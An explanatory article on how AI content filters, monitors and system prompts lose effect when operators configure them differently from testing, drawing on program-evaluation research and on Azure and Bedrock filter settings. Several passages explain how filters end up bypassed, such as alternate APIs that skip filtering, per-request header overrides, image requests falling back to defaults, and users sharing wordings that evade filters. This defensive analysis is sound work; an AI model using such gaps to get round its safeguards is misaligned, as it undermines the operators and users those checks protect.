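# How deployed AI safety measures fail when operators configure them differently from testing

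## What is the difference between a safeguard that does not work and one that was not applied as tested?

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system. Developers usually test safeguards before release with one version of the software, one group of settings and one set of test requests. Other organisations then run them in their own products, often with different settings. When a safeguard fails to prevent harm in one of these products, it may be a poor safeguard, or the organisation may never have run it as tested. These two problems need different fixes, and it is not possible to tell from the harm alone which one occurred. Evaluators of health, education and welfare programmes faced the same difficulty in the 1960s, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

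### Who sets what in a customer-service chatbot

An online furniture shop might put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about deliveries and returns. The shop would pay for access to a language model from a *provider*, the company that develops a model or safeguard and offers it to others. The shop is the *operator*, the organisation that builds or runs a product based on a model and chooses its settings. The shop's customers are the users.

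Several safeguards can help protect a customer from harmful answers. The provider writes a *usage policy*, the rules on what operators and users may do with the model. The shop writes a *system prompt*, standing instructions that it places before the customer's messages, such as to discuss only furniture and pass complaints to a person. A *filter* is a classifier, a program that scores each incoming message or outgoing answer for likely harm and blocks those that score above a set threshold. A *monitor* flags activity for a person or another system to act on, but does not necessarily block it.

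| Safeguard | What the provider typically supplies | What the shop typically decides |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The rules and the penalties for breaking them | How its own staff apply the rules |
| System prompt | Guidance and sample wording | The actual wording, and every later edit |
| Filter | The classifier and a default threshold | Which channels it covers, the threshold, whether it blocks or only labels |
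| Monitor | Detection rules and the form of the alerts | Who receives the alerts and what they do next |

Together, these choices make up the *configuration*. Providers and operators divide them in different ways, and some providers run filters that no operator can switch off. But the shop still controls much of what determines whether a safeguard has any effect, and its staff may never have read the test results.

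### Design failure and implementation failure

A *design failure* occurs when the operator applies a measure as intended and it still does not have its intended effect. If the operator did not apply it as intended, the result is an *implementation failure*, and the outcome does not test the design. For example, if a shop runs a filter exactly as the provider tested it and a customer still gets instructions for making a weapon, the design has failed. If the shop had left the filter set to label messages without blocking them, the same outcome would be very weak evidence of how good the filter is.

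In a 1997 chapter, the evaluation researcher Carol Weiss traced the distinction to Edward Suchman's 1967 book *Evaluative Research*. Suchman separated programmes that never carried out their planned activities from programmes that carried them out but did not achieve the desired effects. He called the second problem theory failure, which is the evaluators' term for design failure. Rogers (2007) revisited Weiss's chapter in *Theory-Based Evaluation*.

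Suchman later defined the two failures slightly differently. In *Evaluation Research*, Chatterjee, Olsen and Holland (1976) reproduce his 1971 diagram, in which an activity sets off a causal process that produces the desired effect. "Program failure" is a break between the activity and the causal process, and "theory failure" is a break between the causal process and the effect. Suppose a classifier runs on every message and misses half of the harmful ones. This is theory failure by the 1967 definition, because the activity took place, but program failure by the 1971 diagram, because running the classifier did not stop those messages. Theory failure in the 1971 sense would mean that the filter stopped them and people came to harm anyway, perhaps because they found the same instructions with a search engine. The 1967 definition suits AI safeguards better because it separates what the operator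 did from what the provider built.

Weiss argued that outcomes usually change through the response an activity provokes, which she called the mechanism. In her example of contraceptive counselling, the mechanism might be the knowledge or confidence that women gain from it. Similarly, a monitor's alert has no preventive effect until an employee reads it and suspends an account.

*The Essence of Program Theory*, a textbook chapter, shows how to diagnose a failure using an imaginary programme that delivers seven apples a week to people in poor health. If the apples never arrive, the implementation has failed. If they arrive and nobody eats them, the failure is one of engagement or adherence. If people eat them but their vitamin C levels stay flat, or the levels rise but health does not improve, the theory has failed. An alert that reaches an inbox and stays unread is also a failure of engagement,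 but that classification alone does not settle whether to blame the shop for not reading it or the design for assuming someone would read four hundred alerts a day.

Evaluators call confusing these two kinds of failure a *type III error*. The name builds on two terms from statistics, type I error for finding an effect that does not exist and type II error for missing one that does. *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* (Carroll, Patterson and colleagues, 2007) credits the term to a 1980 paper by Dobson and Cook. *We start where we are* (Akiba, Powell and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a failure to implement a measure as intended that leads researchers to blame the measure itself for the lack of results. The furniture shop commits this error if it decides after a leak that filters are useless and removes one that it had never set to block. Statisticians have also used the term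 for getting the direction of an effect wrong and for giving the right answer to the wrong question, as *An Alternative Approach to Analyze Ipsative Data. Revisiting Experiential Learning Theory* notes.

### What each result allows one to conclude

Any trial or incident falls into one of four cases, depending on whether the operator applied the safeguard as tested and whether the harm occurred.

| | Harm prevented | Harm not prevented |
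|---|---|---|
| **Applied as tested** | The result fits a working design, though another cause remains possible | Evidence of design failure |
| **Not applied as tested** | No support for the tested design | Implementation failure, and no verdict on the design |

The right-hand column is fairly intuitive. According to James Madison University's guidance for staff who assess student programmes, if students did not learn from a programme that ran with high fidelity, it can reasonably be called ineffective, but if fidelity was low, the poor result is not evidence against the programme. A result in the bottom right cell still does not show that the safeguard works, because a filter that the shop misconfigured might also have failed under the right settings.

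People tend to overlook the bottom left cell. Say the shop's filter was off for three months and no customer complained. Perhaps nobody asked for anything harmful, or the model refused without the filter, or the system prompt limited every conversation to sofas. If the shop then recommends the filter to another retailer because of its clean record, that retailer learns nothing about whether the filter works. James Madison University's guidance makes the general point that crediting a programme for a good result and blaming it for a bad one both assume, without checking, that people received the programme as designed.

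A result in the top left cell does not always mean that the safeguard worked. The apple programme could improve people's health without raising their vitamin C, because they enjoyed talking to whoever delivered the fruit. *The Essence of Program Theory* counts that as a theory failure with a good outcome. A chatbot filter could likewise run as tested in a quarter when no one attempted anything harmful. To credit the filter, the shop would need to know that harmful requests arrived and that the filter stopped them.

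An intervention can fail both because its design is flawed and because it was not applied as planned. Mann, Shaw and colleagues (2019), in *Can implementation failure or intervention failure explain the result*, studied a British trial with 33 general practices and 1,546 patients, each of whom had at least three long-term conditions. Practices in the intervention group were to give every patient two comprehensive health reviews. The trial found no effect on quality of life. Only 49% of the patients received both reviews, and another 30% were partially reviewed. In the reviews that did take place, staff delivered more than 90% of the intended components. Some of the shortfall came from the design, including training that did not prepare clinicians for the care planning they were asked to do. Mann and colleagues concluded that both kinds of failure had contributed. When the two cannot be separated,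 they recommend asking which causes of the poor implementation a redesign could remove.

That advice also applies to AI safeguards, and it limits how far a provider can blame failures on misconfiguration. If most operators set a filter wrongly in the same way, the settings page is part of the problem. Chatterjee and colleagues made a similar point in 1976. They argued that when a programme does not affect the causal process it was supposed to affect, it is not enough to call this program failure, because the result also gives grounds to question the theory.

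Evaluators distinguish *efficacy*, the effect of a measure under controlled conditions, from *effectiveness*, its effect in routine use. A provider's test score measures efficacy. Operators are not necessarily responsible for the whole gap between the two. *Adoption, reach, and implementation of a cancer education intervention*, a study set in African American churches, allows for the possibility that people deploy a measure correctly and it is still ineffective in the new setting. A filter that the provider tested on English messages could fail this way in a Polish shop, even with every setting unchanged, because the shop's requests differ from those in the test.

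### Fidelity and its parts

*Fidelity* is the degree to which an operator or anyone else delivers a measure as its designers intended. Carroll and colleagues found five elements of fidelity in the literature but no agreement on how they fitted together, so they proposed a simpler structure. In their structure, measuring fidelity means measuring *adherence*, which has four parts: content, coverage, frequency and duration. Four other factors, the *moderators*, raise or lower adherence. They wrote about parent training, drug treatment and school health programmes, so the right-hand columns below are an analogy.

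| Part of adherence | In a health or social programme | In an AI safeguard | How the shop could depart from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The "active ingredients", such as a drug or a skill | Classifier version, threshold, action, wording of instructions | It sets the filter to label instead of block |
| Coverage | Whether everyone who should receive the programme does | The share of traffic, channels and languages that passes through the safeguard | It adds a messaging-app channel and does not connect the filter |
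| Frequency | How often sessions take place | Whether the safeguard checks every message or only a sample | It scores the opening message of a conversation and no others |
| Duration | How long the programme runs | Whether the safeguard stays active through long conversations and later updates | It switches the monitor off after the launch month |

A product's content can change while its name stays the same. Researchers tested Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot, as a scripted program, but it later ran with generative AI added.

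The moderators are harder to apply to AI safeguards. *Intervention complexity* covers how many parts a measure has and how vaguely its designers describe it. For a safeguard, this means the number of settings and the clarity of the documentation. An instruction to "use an appropriate threshold", for example, is vague. Carroll and colleagues cite a study in which general practitioners were almost twice as likely to follow clear, detailed recommendations as vague ones. *Facilitation strategies* are manuals, training, monitoring and feedback. For an AI provider, the equivalents are sensible defaults, set-up guides and a warning when a filter receives no traffic. Carroll and colleagues admit that no study had yet measured whether such support moderates fidelity, so in 2007 its value was a plausible assumption.

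*Quality of delivery* is how well people carry out the measure. It matters little for a filter, which applies the same rule every time, but a great deal for a monitor whose alerts go to a tired employee at the end of a shift. Akiba and colleagues interviewed 22 researchers about measuring fidelity, and one of them said that the more discretion a person has in carrying out a strategy, the harder it is to measure whether they did. For example, a log can record a threshold more easily than it can record whether someone thought about an alert before closing it.

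*Participant responsiveness* is the degree to which people accept and engage with a measure. Carroll and colleagues include both the staff who deliver it and the people who receive it. Teachers in one study dropped parts of a health programme when their pupils seemed bored. Shop employees who see the filter block ordinary customers may similarly raise its threshold. The analogy is weakest for users, because some chatbot users look for ways around a filter, whereas patients may forget a pill but rarely try to defeat the treatment.

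Carroll and colleagues accept local adaptation as long as the *essential components* remain, meaning the parts the measure needs to have its effect. Where nobody has identified those parts, they call for fidelity to the whole. *Implementation Fidelity* (Rhoads, Montrosse-Moorhead and colleagues, 2025) contrasts general frameworks of this kind, which measure the same dimensions in every programme, with frameworks that derive what to measure from how a particular programme is supposed to work. In their view, either kind may suit a given evaluation better, and problems come from a mismatch, such as using a checklist of prescribed sessions to evaluate Japanese lesson study, a form of professional development in which teachers are meant to organise their own groups. Some AI safeguards are also designed to be adapted. A provider's template for a system prompt may expect the shop to fill in its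 own rules, so an edit there is not a departure from the safeguard as tested, but a change to the filter's action is. Carroll's list therefore works best for finding what might have changed, and whether a given change matters depends on how the particular safeguard produces its effect.

### A worked calculation

An invented case shows how ordinary departures add up. In the provider's test the filter blocks 95% of harmful requests. The shop connects it to the website and forgets the messaging app, so it covers 80% of traffic. On a quarter of the covered traffic, the pages for logged-in customers, a developer who worried about losing sales has set it to label only. The share of harmful requests that it blocks is the detection rate, times the share covered, times the share of that on which blocking is active:

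0.95 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.57

So the filter blocks 57% of harmful requests and 43% get through, where the test result would have led the shop to expect 5%.

Out of 1,000 harmful requests, 200 never reach the filter and another 200 pass through it in label-only mode. Of the remaining 600, it blocks 570 and misses 30. In total, 430 requests get through, 30 because of the classifier's errors in blocking mode and 400 because of the configuration. A perfect classifier would raise the blocked share from 57% to only 60%, while switching the logged-in pages from labelling to blocking would raise it to 76% with the same classifier. If the provider retested the classifier alone, it would again measure a 95% catch rate and might report that nothing was wrong.

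The calculation assumes that the classifier detects real requests as well as it detects test requests. It also assumes that harmful requests are spread evenly across the traffic, so that the messaging app, with 20% of all messages, carries 20% of the harmful ones, and the label-only pages likewise carry a proportional share. This second assumption is weaker, because someone whose request the website blocks can try the app, and if it works there, they have good reason to stay and tell others. The formula should use the share of *harmful requests* on covered routes, for which the share of traffic is only a stand-in.

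| Share of harmful requests on the uncovered route | Blocked | Get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.25% | 28.75% |
| 20% (even spread) | 57% | 43% |
| 50% | about 35.6% | about 64.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

The filter still covers 80% of the shop's traffic in the last row, and a report that gave only this figure would look the same in all four cases.

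## How much of a proven measure's effect survives when other people run it?

In some well-documented cases, almost none of a measure's effect survives when other people run it. Researchers who study health and social programmes call the loss of effect between a trial and routine use a *voltage drop*, after the voltage lost along a cable. Part of the drop can be an illusion, because the trial may have overstated the effect. How much a study can show about the cause depends on its design. Before-and-after comparisons cannot separate the measure's effect from the effects of everything else that changed, and comparisons between well-run and badly run sites cannot separate it from the effects of whatever made some sites well run. An experiment that assigns the implementer at random avoids both problems.

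### A surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in a whole province

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. The items include the patient's identity, known allergies, timely antibiotics and a count of sponges and needles. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, and found that deaths and complications both fell sharply.

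Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist, and the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after they adopted a checklist. They found no statistically significant reduction in deaths or complications.

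| | Eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | Ontario (Urbach and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Sample, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Relative fall in deaths | 47% | 8% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Relative fall in complications | 36% | 1% |
| Adherence | 56.7% of patients received all six steps that the researchers tracked | Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010 |

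Dividing the second column by the first gives a very rough estimate that Ontario kept about 18% of the original reduction in deaths and 3% of the reduction in complications. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death in Ontario runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, so the province may have kept over 40% of the effect on deaths or none of it. Even a 20% reduction is less than half the 43% reduction that a meta-analysis of three earlier studies found.

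The two studies also covered different kinds of surgery. About 61% of Ontario's procedures were day cases, against roughly 10% in the eight hospitals, and day patients rarely die. Deaths fell from 1.71% to 1.58% among Ontario's inpatients and from 0.9% to 0.6% in the four high-income hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, but neither drop was statistically significant. So the gap in deaths looks smaller when one compares Ontario with similar hospitals, but the gap in complications remains, because complications in those four hospitals fell from 10.3% to 7.1%.

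Urbach and colleagues leave open whether Ontario's surgical teams did not follow the checklist properly (an implementation failure) or the checklist does less than earlier studies suggested (a design failure). The province did not require formal team training or standardise how hospitals introduced the checklist, but 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational programme. *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (The Hospitalist, 2014) reports that Dr. Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted the near-perfect compliance figures in an editorial. In a Longwoods article, a group that included leaders of the checklist's introduction in Canada objected to the study's method and conclusions, and worried that the study would harm patients. They knew the roll-out first-hand but also had a stake in its success.

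The adherence figures give some reason to side with Leape. In the original trial, with researchers watching closely, just over half of the patients received all six tracked steps. In Ontario, a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, decided whether the team had completed the checklist. The Ontario hospitals were probably counting something easier, since their teams are unlikely to have been far more thorough than those in a supervised trial. An operator that reports a filter as "enabled" on 98% of its products is also counting something easier than whether the filter is used as it was in testing.

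Neither study had a control group, so each estimate of the checklist's effect includes the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Haynes and colleagues kept their study under a year to limit the influence of background trends, and showed that no single hospital accounted for the result. They could not fully separate the checklist's effect from the *Hawthorne effect*, people's tendency to do better when they know someone is studying them. At one hospital, 94.1% of patients received all six steps before the checklist was introduced and 94.2% afterwards, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The team briefings, for which the researchers could not measure adherence, may have helped, or the cause may have been something other than the checklist.

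Results also varied among Ontario's hospitals, with complications falling significantly at six and rising significantly at three. If only those six had published their results, the checklist would have looked like a success. Urbach and colleagues suspect that journals publish more of the favourable hospital studies. Their own study covered nearly the whole province, which protects its result from this selection.

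### The same contract from two employers in Kenya

Earlier trials in western Kenya and India had found that teachers on short-term contracts raised pupils' test scores. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) extended the scheme to all eight Kenyan provinces in a randomised trial within a nationwide reform of teacher hiring in government primary schools. The trial, outlined in *Scaling-up Proven Education Interventions* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2012), compared two implementers, an international charity and the Ministry of Education. Teachers hired by the charity raised test scores significantly, but those hired by the government on identical contracts had no effect.

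This trial is much stronger evidence about implementation than the checklist studies. Schools were assigned at random, so the two groups differed only by chance, and better schools are unlikely to explain the gap. A background trend is also an unlikely explanation, because both groups were part of the same reform. The written terms were the same too, which leaves who ran the programme as the remaining explanation.

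"Who ran it" still covers many things, including recruitment, supervision, payment and relations with the rest of the school system. Bold and colleagues found that observable differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. In *Scaling Up What Works*, an earlier working paper on the trial, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues attributed the gap to practical constraints on implementation and political forces triggered by the programme's expansion. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not randomise these factors, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. If it is right, a small pilot by the same ministry might have gone well, because it would have given few people a reason to oppose it.

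The trial compared only one charity with one government, so it does not show that charities are generally better at running programmes. An AI provider could easily borrow its design by setting up the filter for a random half of its new customers, leaving the other half to do it alone, and sending both groups the same test requests. The difference in results would show how much the filter's performance depends on who sets it up. Random assignment matters because customers who choose help may be more careful in general than those who decline it.

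### What better-run sites can and cannot show

Most evidence on implementation comes from comparing sites or participants within a programme. In *Implementation Matters*, Durlak and DuPre (2008) reviewed over 500 quantitative studies of programmes that promote health or prevent problems, and concluded that the level of implementation affects outcomes. From 81 further reports, they identified at least 23 contextual factors that influence how well an organisation implements a programme. The research organisation Child Trends (2011) cites another review, of school-based prevention, in which implementation quality was the most important programme feature associated with results.

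The agreement among so many studies is good evidence that better implementation is associated with better outcomes. It is weaker evidence of how much a site would gain by improving its implementation, because sites that follow a programme closely may also have better managers, more money or easier cases.

A Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues discuss shows how large this distortion might be. After the hospital made the surgical checklist mandatory, staff completed it fully for only 39% of operations. Among those patients, the odds of death were 77% lower than before the checklist. They were no lower among patients with a partly completed checklist, and 57% higher among patients with none. Completing the last few items is very unlikely to account for so large a difference. Teams have less time for a checklist when they rush a dying patient into surgery, so the sickest patients may be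 more likely to have an unfinished one. Urbach and colleagues think this selection probably explains much of the apparent harm from non-compliance.

It can also be hard to tell which aspect of implementation mattered. *Putting the Pieces Together*, a paper on prevention programmes, treats fidelity, quality of delivery, adaptation and participant responsiveness as separate influences, and notes that few studies examine more than one of them. Researchers who measure only fidelity may therefore attribute to fidelity an effect that came from skilled staff.

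A measure's effect does not necessarily grow in proportion to how faithfully people implement it. *Why Evidence-Backed Programs Might Fall Short in Your School* (Hill, 2021) describes Hill and Anna Erickson's analysis of 72 studies of school programmes. Programmes that schools implemented with low fidelity rarely helped pupils, but moderate and high fidelity tended to produce positive effects of similar size. It would be risky to assume that moderate fidelity is also enough for AI safeguards, since a filter in label-only mode can match the tested version in every other respect and block nothing.

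Many organisations that set out to adopt a programme never deliver it. *The relative value of Pre-Implementation stages for successful implementation of evidence-informed programs* (Alley, Chapman and colleagues, 2023) reports that, of 1,287 sites that set out to adopt one of 27 programmes, only 35% ever delivered a service to a client. If the sites were of equal size and every site that started got the full benefit, the programmes would still have achieved only about a third of their potential benefit across all the sites that tried. Studies that include only active sites leave out this loss.

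Sites that completed more of the preparatory steps were more likely to start, but part of that link is built into the measure, because a site that gives up early cannot complete the later steps. The differences between programmes are more informative. Start-up rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and the choice of programme accounted for 57% of the variation in whether a site started. Some of this may reflect the kinds of organisation that choose each programme, but it would also fit with some programmes being much harder to adopt than others.

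### Where the effect goes

Trial sites are usually atypical. Haynes and colleagues chose hospitals from different regions and levels of wealth, but they also required each one to have a co-investigator leading the project and support from management. A typical hospital may have neither. The AI equivalent is a pilot with a customer that volunteered, has its own security staff and wants the safeguard to work.

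Trials also have extra staff. Each of the eight hospitals had a full-time data collector with no clinical duties. The lead researchers visited every site, held a teleconference with each local team and sent a training video, and each local lead learned where their hospital's care was falling short. Ontario's hospitals, by comparison, could consult a how-to guide. Similarly, a provider's engineers may choose the threshold and read the logs for a pilot customer, while hundreds of later customers get a documentation page.

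Sometimes a programme outgrows its staff. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a digital health programme that did well in a pilot but proved ineffective in a larger trial. The non-profit running it had limited staff, so each additional patient delayed help for others. A monitor could have the same problem, even with its settings unchanged, if an operator doubled its traffic and kept the same two people reading alerts.

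Supervision tends to end with the trial, and the trained staff leave. Hill estimates that average teacher turnover is around 20% a year. At that rate, a school that trains its staff once would have about half of them left after three years (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), assuming departures are spread evenly. She also warns that other initiatives, such as a competing curriculum or a new rubric for observing lessons, crowd programmes out. Similarly, an operator's staff may remember the reason for a threshold only while the person who chose it still works there.

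The purpose of a measure can also change. In the eight hospitals, local teams used the checklist to fix weaknesses they had just measured. Ontario's hospitals adopted it in response to a plan to publish their compliance rates, which gave them a reason to complete the form whether or not anyone was listening. Liu and colleagues connect this behaviour to *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a metric stops being a good one once it becomes a target. An operator that installs a filter because a client asks on a questionnaire whether it has one can truthfully answer yes with the filter in label-only mode.

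Some of the missing effect never existed, because the original studies overstated it. Hill notes that most of the studies in many meta-analyses are small pilots, which tend to report larger effects than anyone later achieves under real conditions. Small studies produce more extreme results by chance, and the impressive ones attract attention. An organisation can therefore copy a programme perfectly and still fall short of the published figure. Calling that shortfall an implementation failure would be unfair, and retraining the staff would not fix it.

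### Should operators copy a measure exactly or adapt it?

Researchers disagree about what organisations should do with a programme once a trial has supported it. One side holds that a trial supports only the version it tested, and that changes tend to make the programme less effective. Housing First illustrates this concern. It gives homeless people with mental illness and addiction a permanent home without first requiring them to stop using drugs or alcohol. For *The housing first model (HFM) fidelity index* (2013), Watson, Orwat and colleagues interviewed 19 administrators and managers of programmes they had identified as Housing First. They discarded five of the interviews because those programmes followed a strict abstinence-based approach, which the model was meant to replace. Staff at Pathways to Housing, often credited with the first such programme, had begun to call their own version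 "Pathways Housing First" to distinguish it from the others.

Advocates of adaptation reply that local conditions force changes and that a programme works only if it fits those conditions. Watson and colleagues cite an evaluation of substance-abuse services in which all 14 sites departed from the plan because of difficulties particular to each. They also cite a study in which nine programmes for homeless people modified an intensive treatment model, knowing that this would lower their fidelity to it. This evidence shows that departures are common but not that they help, and an organisation under pressure may drop the most expensive parts of a programme and call that adaptation.

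In *What We Need in Education is More Integrity*, LeMahieu (2011) argues on behalf of the Carnegie Foundation, an American education organisation, against strict fidelity, meaning running a programme exactly as it was tested. He points out that a published effect is an average over many classrooms and may not have occurred in any one of them. He also argues that trials strip a programme of its context to explain its effect, so copying it exactly is unlikely to reproduce the result and may not be possible. He proposes *integrity* of implementation instead, which he defines as "do what matters most and works best while accommodating local needs and circumstances".

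He is right that an average is a poor guide to any one site, but he overstates the argument. An average effect is still a reasonable starting estimate for a school that knows nothing else. His practical advice is more moderate. He wants designers to enforce a programme's essential characteristics and schools to test whether their local changes are improvements.

That puts him fairly close to Carroll and colleagues, who take the middle position of fixing the essential components and leaving the rest free. Watson and colleagues tried to identify those components for Housing First. From case studies of four organisations they drew six broad elements, such as few conditions for entry and active efforts to prevent eviction. The 14 administrators and managers left after exclusions then rated the importance of 129 items from 0 to 4. All gave assigned case managers a 4, while regular urine tests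 averaged 0.21. The resulting index could distinguish Housing First from abstinence-based programmes in a sample of 51.

This is a good way to find out what practitioners think defines the model, but it cannot establish which parts produce the effect, because nobody removed a part to see what happened. Anyone who asks an AI provider which settings are essential has the same problem. If the provider has tested only one configuration, its answer is an informed guess.

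The checklist trial suggests that an overall fidelity score can mislead. At one of the eight hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, the largest drop of any site. No patient there received all six tracked steps before or after the checklist was introduced, so by that measure the hospital's fidelity was zero. But the share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 29.8% to 96.2%, and infections of the surgical wound fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Data from one hospital without a control group cannot prove that antibiotics were responsible, but the most likely explanation is that this one step produced most of the improvement because the hospital had usually omitted it before.

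A measure may also work better if staff follow it as written before adapting it. Hill describes a randomised study by James Kim of Harvard and colleagues in which one group of teachers followed a reading programme closely for a year and then adapted it the next year, for example by matching books better to pupils' reading levels. Their pupils did better than those whose teachers kept following the programme as written or adapted it from the start, probably because people make better changes to something they already understand. For an AI operator, this would mean running the tested settings for a while and looking at what they block before changing any of them.

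### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

The working paper by Liu and colleagues is the fullest attempt among these works to apply implementation science to algorithms. It covers automated decision systems, such as tools that score a defendant's risk of reoffending or a patient's risk of returning to hospital. A judge sees the score before deciding whether to detain someone, while a hospital uses it after discharge to decide who gets extra support, even though the two prediction tasks look almost identical on paper. Liu and colleagues argue that such differences in context largely determine what a system achieves, and that buyers often cannot predict this from a vendor's accuracy figures.

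Between 2017 and 2019, researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomly varied whether judges saw a risk score for a given case. Showing the score had a negligible effect on the judges' decisions overall. Another trial randomised employment caseworkers' access to a tool that recommended programmes for job seekers, and those given access largely ignored it. Both results apply quite directly to AI monitors, whose alerts people can also ignore.

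They apply less directly to filters and system prompts. Liu and colleagues limit their scope to decisions that institutions make about people, and leave out online platforms and individual consumers. They say their framework covers generative AI when an institution uses it for such decisions. Extending it to the safeguards on a shop's chatbot seems reasonable but goes beyond what they claim.

The biggest difference between AI and public health is that software settings can be copied exactly. An operator can use the provider's threshold, and a program can quickly compare the two configurations, but a hospital can't install another hospital's operating team. The content of a measure, which public-health researchers struggle to reproduce, should therefore be easy to reproduce in AI. This makes some voltage drop (the loss of effect when other people run a measure) much less excusable. A provider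 could prevent it by shipping the tested settings as the default and warning operators who change them.

However, identical settings do not guarantee an identical effect, and in some ways this problem is harder in AI than in medicine. Once one user finds a wording that gets around a filter, others can copy it. The filter can then become less effective month after month, even though its settings still match those tested exactly. The nearest parallel in medicine is bacteria becoming resistant to an antibiotic. This possible decline is a reason to keep measuring the filter's effect as well as its settings.

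Providers also replace the models behind chatbots. The operator's filter and system prompt may stay the same, but earlier tests of the whole system were run on a different product. A hospital, by contrast, can use the same 19-item checklist for years, and an old trial of it remains relevant.

Mistakes also spread differently. Ontario's 101 hospitals could each fail differently, and some did better than others, but when thousands of operators accept the same bad default, it affects them all on the same day. The repair can be just as quick, unlike anything in public health, because one update may fix the setting for every operator that has not overridden it.

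AI providers' biggest disadvantage is that they have little data on outcomes. Urbach and colleagues could count deaths in over 200,000 operations because Ontario already recorded them. A chatbot operator rarely learns whether a customer acted on a harmful answer, or whether someone the filter blocked found the same information elsewhere. Even a provider that randomised the set-up of its filter across a thousand shops would mostly measure how many harmful messages got through, and would have to guess how much harm followed.

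## Which filter settings can an operator change, and what does each change do?

Microsoft Azure, Google's Gemini services and Amazon Bedrock sell access to models with filters that the operator can adjust. An operator can change how severe or how likely harm must be before a filter blocks a message, whether the filter blocks at all, which text it checks, and whether it finishes checking before the user sees the answer. Many of these changes take one click or one line of code. The providers also revise their defaults, so any description of those defaults needs a date.

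### The path of one request

Suppose a customer asks the furniture shop's chatbot whether she can return a sofa after 30 days. The shop's software adds the system prompt and a page from the returns policy, and sends everything to the provider. An input filter checks the text, the model writes an answer, and an output filter checks the answer before the customer reads it.

| Step | What the operator can set |
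|---|---|
| The shop's software sends the request | Which filter settings apply to it |
| The input filter checks the text | Categories of harm, thresholds, blocking or labelling, which parts of the text to check |
| The model looks something up, if it can | Whether a filter checks what goes out and what comes back |
| The output filter checks the answer | Thresholds, blocking or labelling |
| The customer receives the answer | Whether it appears before or after the check |

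The model can also refuse a harmful request by itself, so switching a filter off does not remove all protection.

### Which filter applies to the request

An Azure operator creates a named set of filter settings and attaches it to a *deployment*, a model that the operator has set up for its software to call. The December 2025 version of Microsoft's *Configure content filters* also describes a header, a line of instructions sent with a request, that overrides the deployment's filter for that request only. Microsoft still offered this option in its May 2026 guide.

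The override is useful when one deployment serves several products, but the settings page may not show the filter that is running. A developer at the shop might create a lenient filter for an experiment and leave its name in the website's code. Every message from the website would then go through the lenient filter, while the settings page still listed the strict one. Azure returns an error for a misspelled name but accepts the name of any existing filter. The header also does not work for requests that contain images, for which Azure uses the default filter. If the shop relied on the header to apply a stricter filter, that filter would not run when a customer attached a photo of a broken chair leg.

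An *agent* is a chatbot that can take actions, such as looking up an order. An Azure agent can have its own filter settings. According to Microsoft's June 2026 overview, these fully replace the underlying model's settings, and an agent without its own settings inherits the model's. Tightening the model's filter therefore doesn't affect an agent that has its own settings.

According to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, models that operators rent from Azure's catalogue through "serverless" deployments have a filter by default, which the operator can switch off with a toggle. Requests sent through any API (the interface between two programs) other than Microsoft's Model Inference API also bypass this filter, and they go unfiltered unless the operator adds filtering separately. A developer could therefore lose the filter by choosing another API, without opening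 the filter settings.

Many operators also send all their requests to the provider through a *gateway*, a relay program with its own default settings. For example, a gateway from the software company MuleSoft uses Azure's classifier and by default rejects content rated 2 or higher on a severity scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6. If those numbers match Azure's four severity levels in order, MuleSoft's default is one step stricter than Azure's. Two operators who both report using "Azure's filter with default settings" could then be blocking content at different severity levels.

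### How high to set the threshold

Azure's main classifiers cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate the severity of each text as safe, low, medium or high. In December 2025 the filter blocked medium- and high-severity text by default, in both users' messages and the model's answers, and Microsoft listed the same default in June 2026. Any customer can set the filter to block low-severity text as well, or to block only high-severity text.

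Microsoft classes instructions for a violent act against a person and advice on how to self-harm as medium severity. An operator that raises the threshold one step, from medium to high, perhaps because customers complained about blocked messages, sets the filter to let both through.

"High" has opposite effects on Azure and Bedrock, so a developer who copies the setting from one platform to the other will get the wrong level of filtering. A "high" threshold on Azure blocks the least, but on Bedrock the operator chooses the level of filtering, according to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, so "High" filters the most.

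Microsoft has confused the two directions in its own documentation. The June 2026 overview labels the low setting "Least restrictive", although the same table shows that this setting flags everything from low severity upwards. The May 2026 guide advises operators to start restrictive by choosing "higher severity thresholds" and to adjust downward later. On Microsoft's scale, an operator who followed this advice would start with the loosest filter and have good reason to believe it was restrictive.

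Numeric ratings are not much easier to compare. To test several commercial filters together, *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) had to convert their ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Azure's tool returned whole numbers from 0 to 7, Google's Model Armor returned whole numbers from 0 to 3, and OpenAI's moderation tool returned a continuous score. After conversion, a threshold of 0.5 blocks text rated 4 or higher on Azure and 2 or higher on Model Armor. The conversion spaces each tool's levels almost evenly, but this does not show that a 4 on Azure and a 2 on Model Armor describe equally harmful text.

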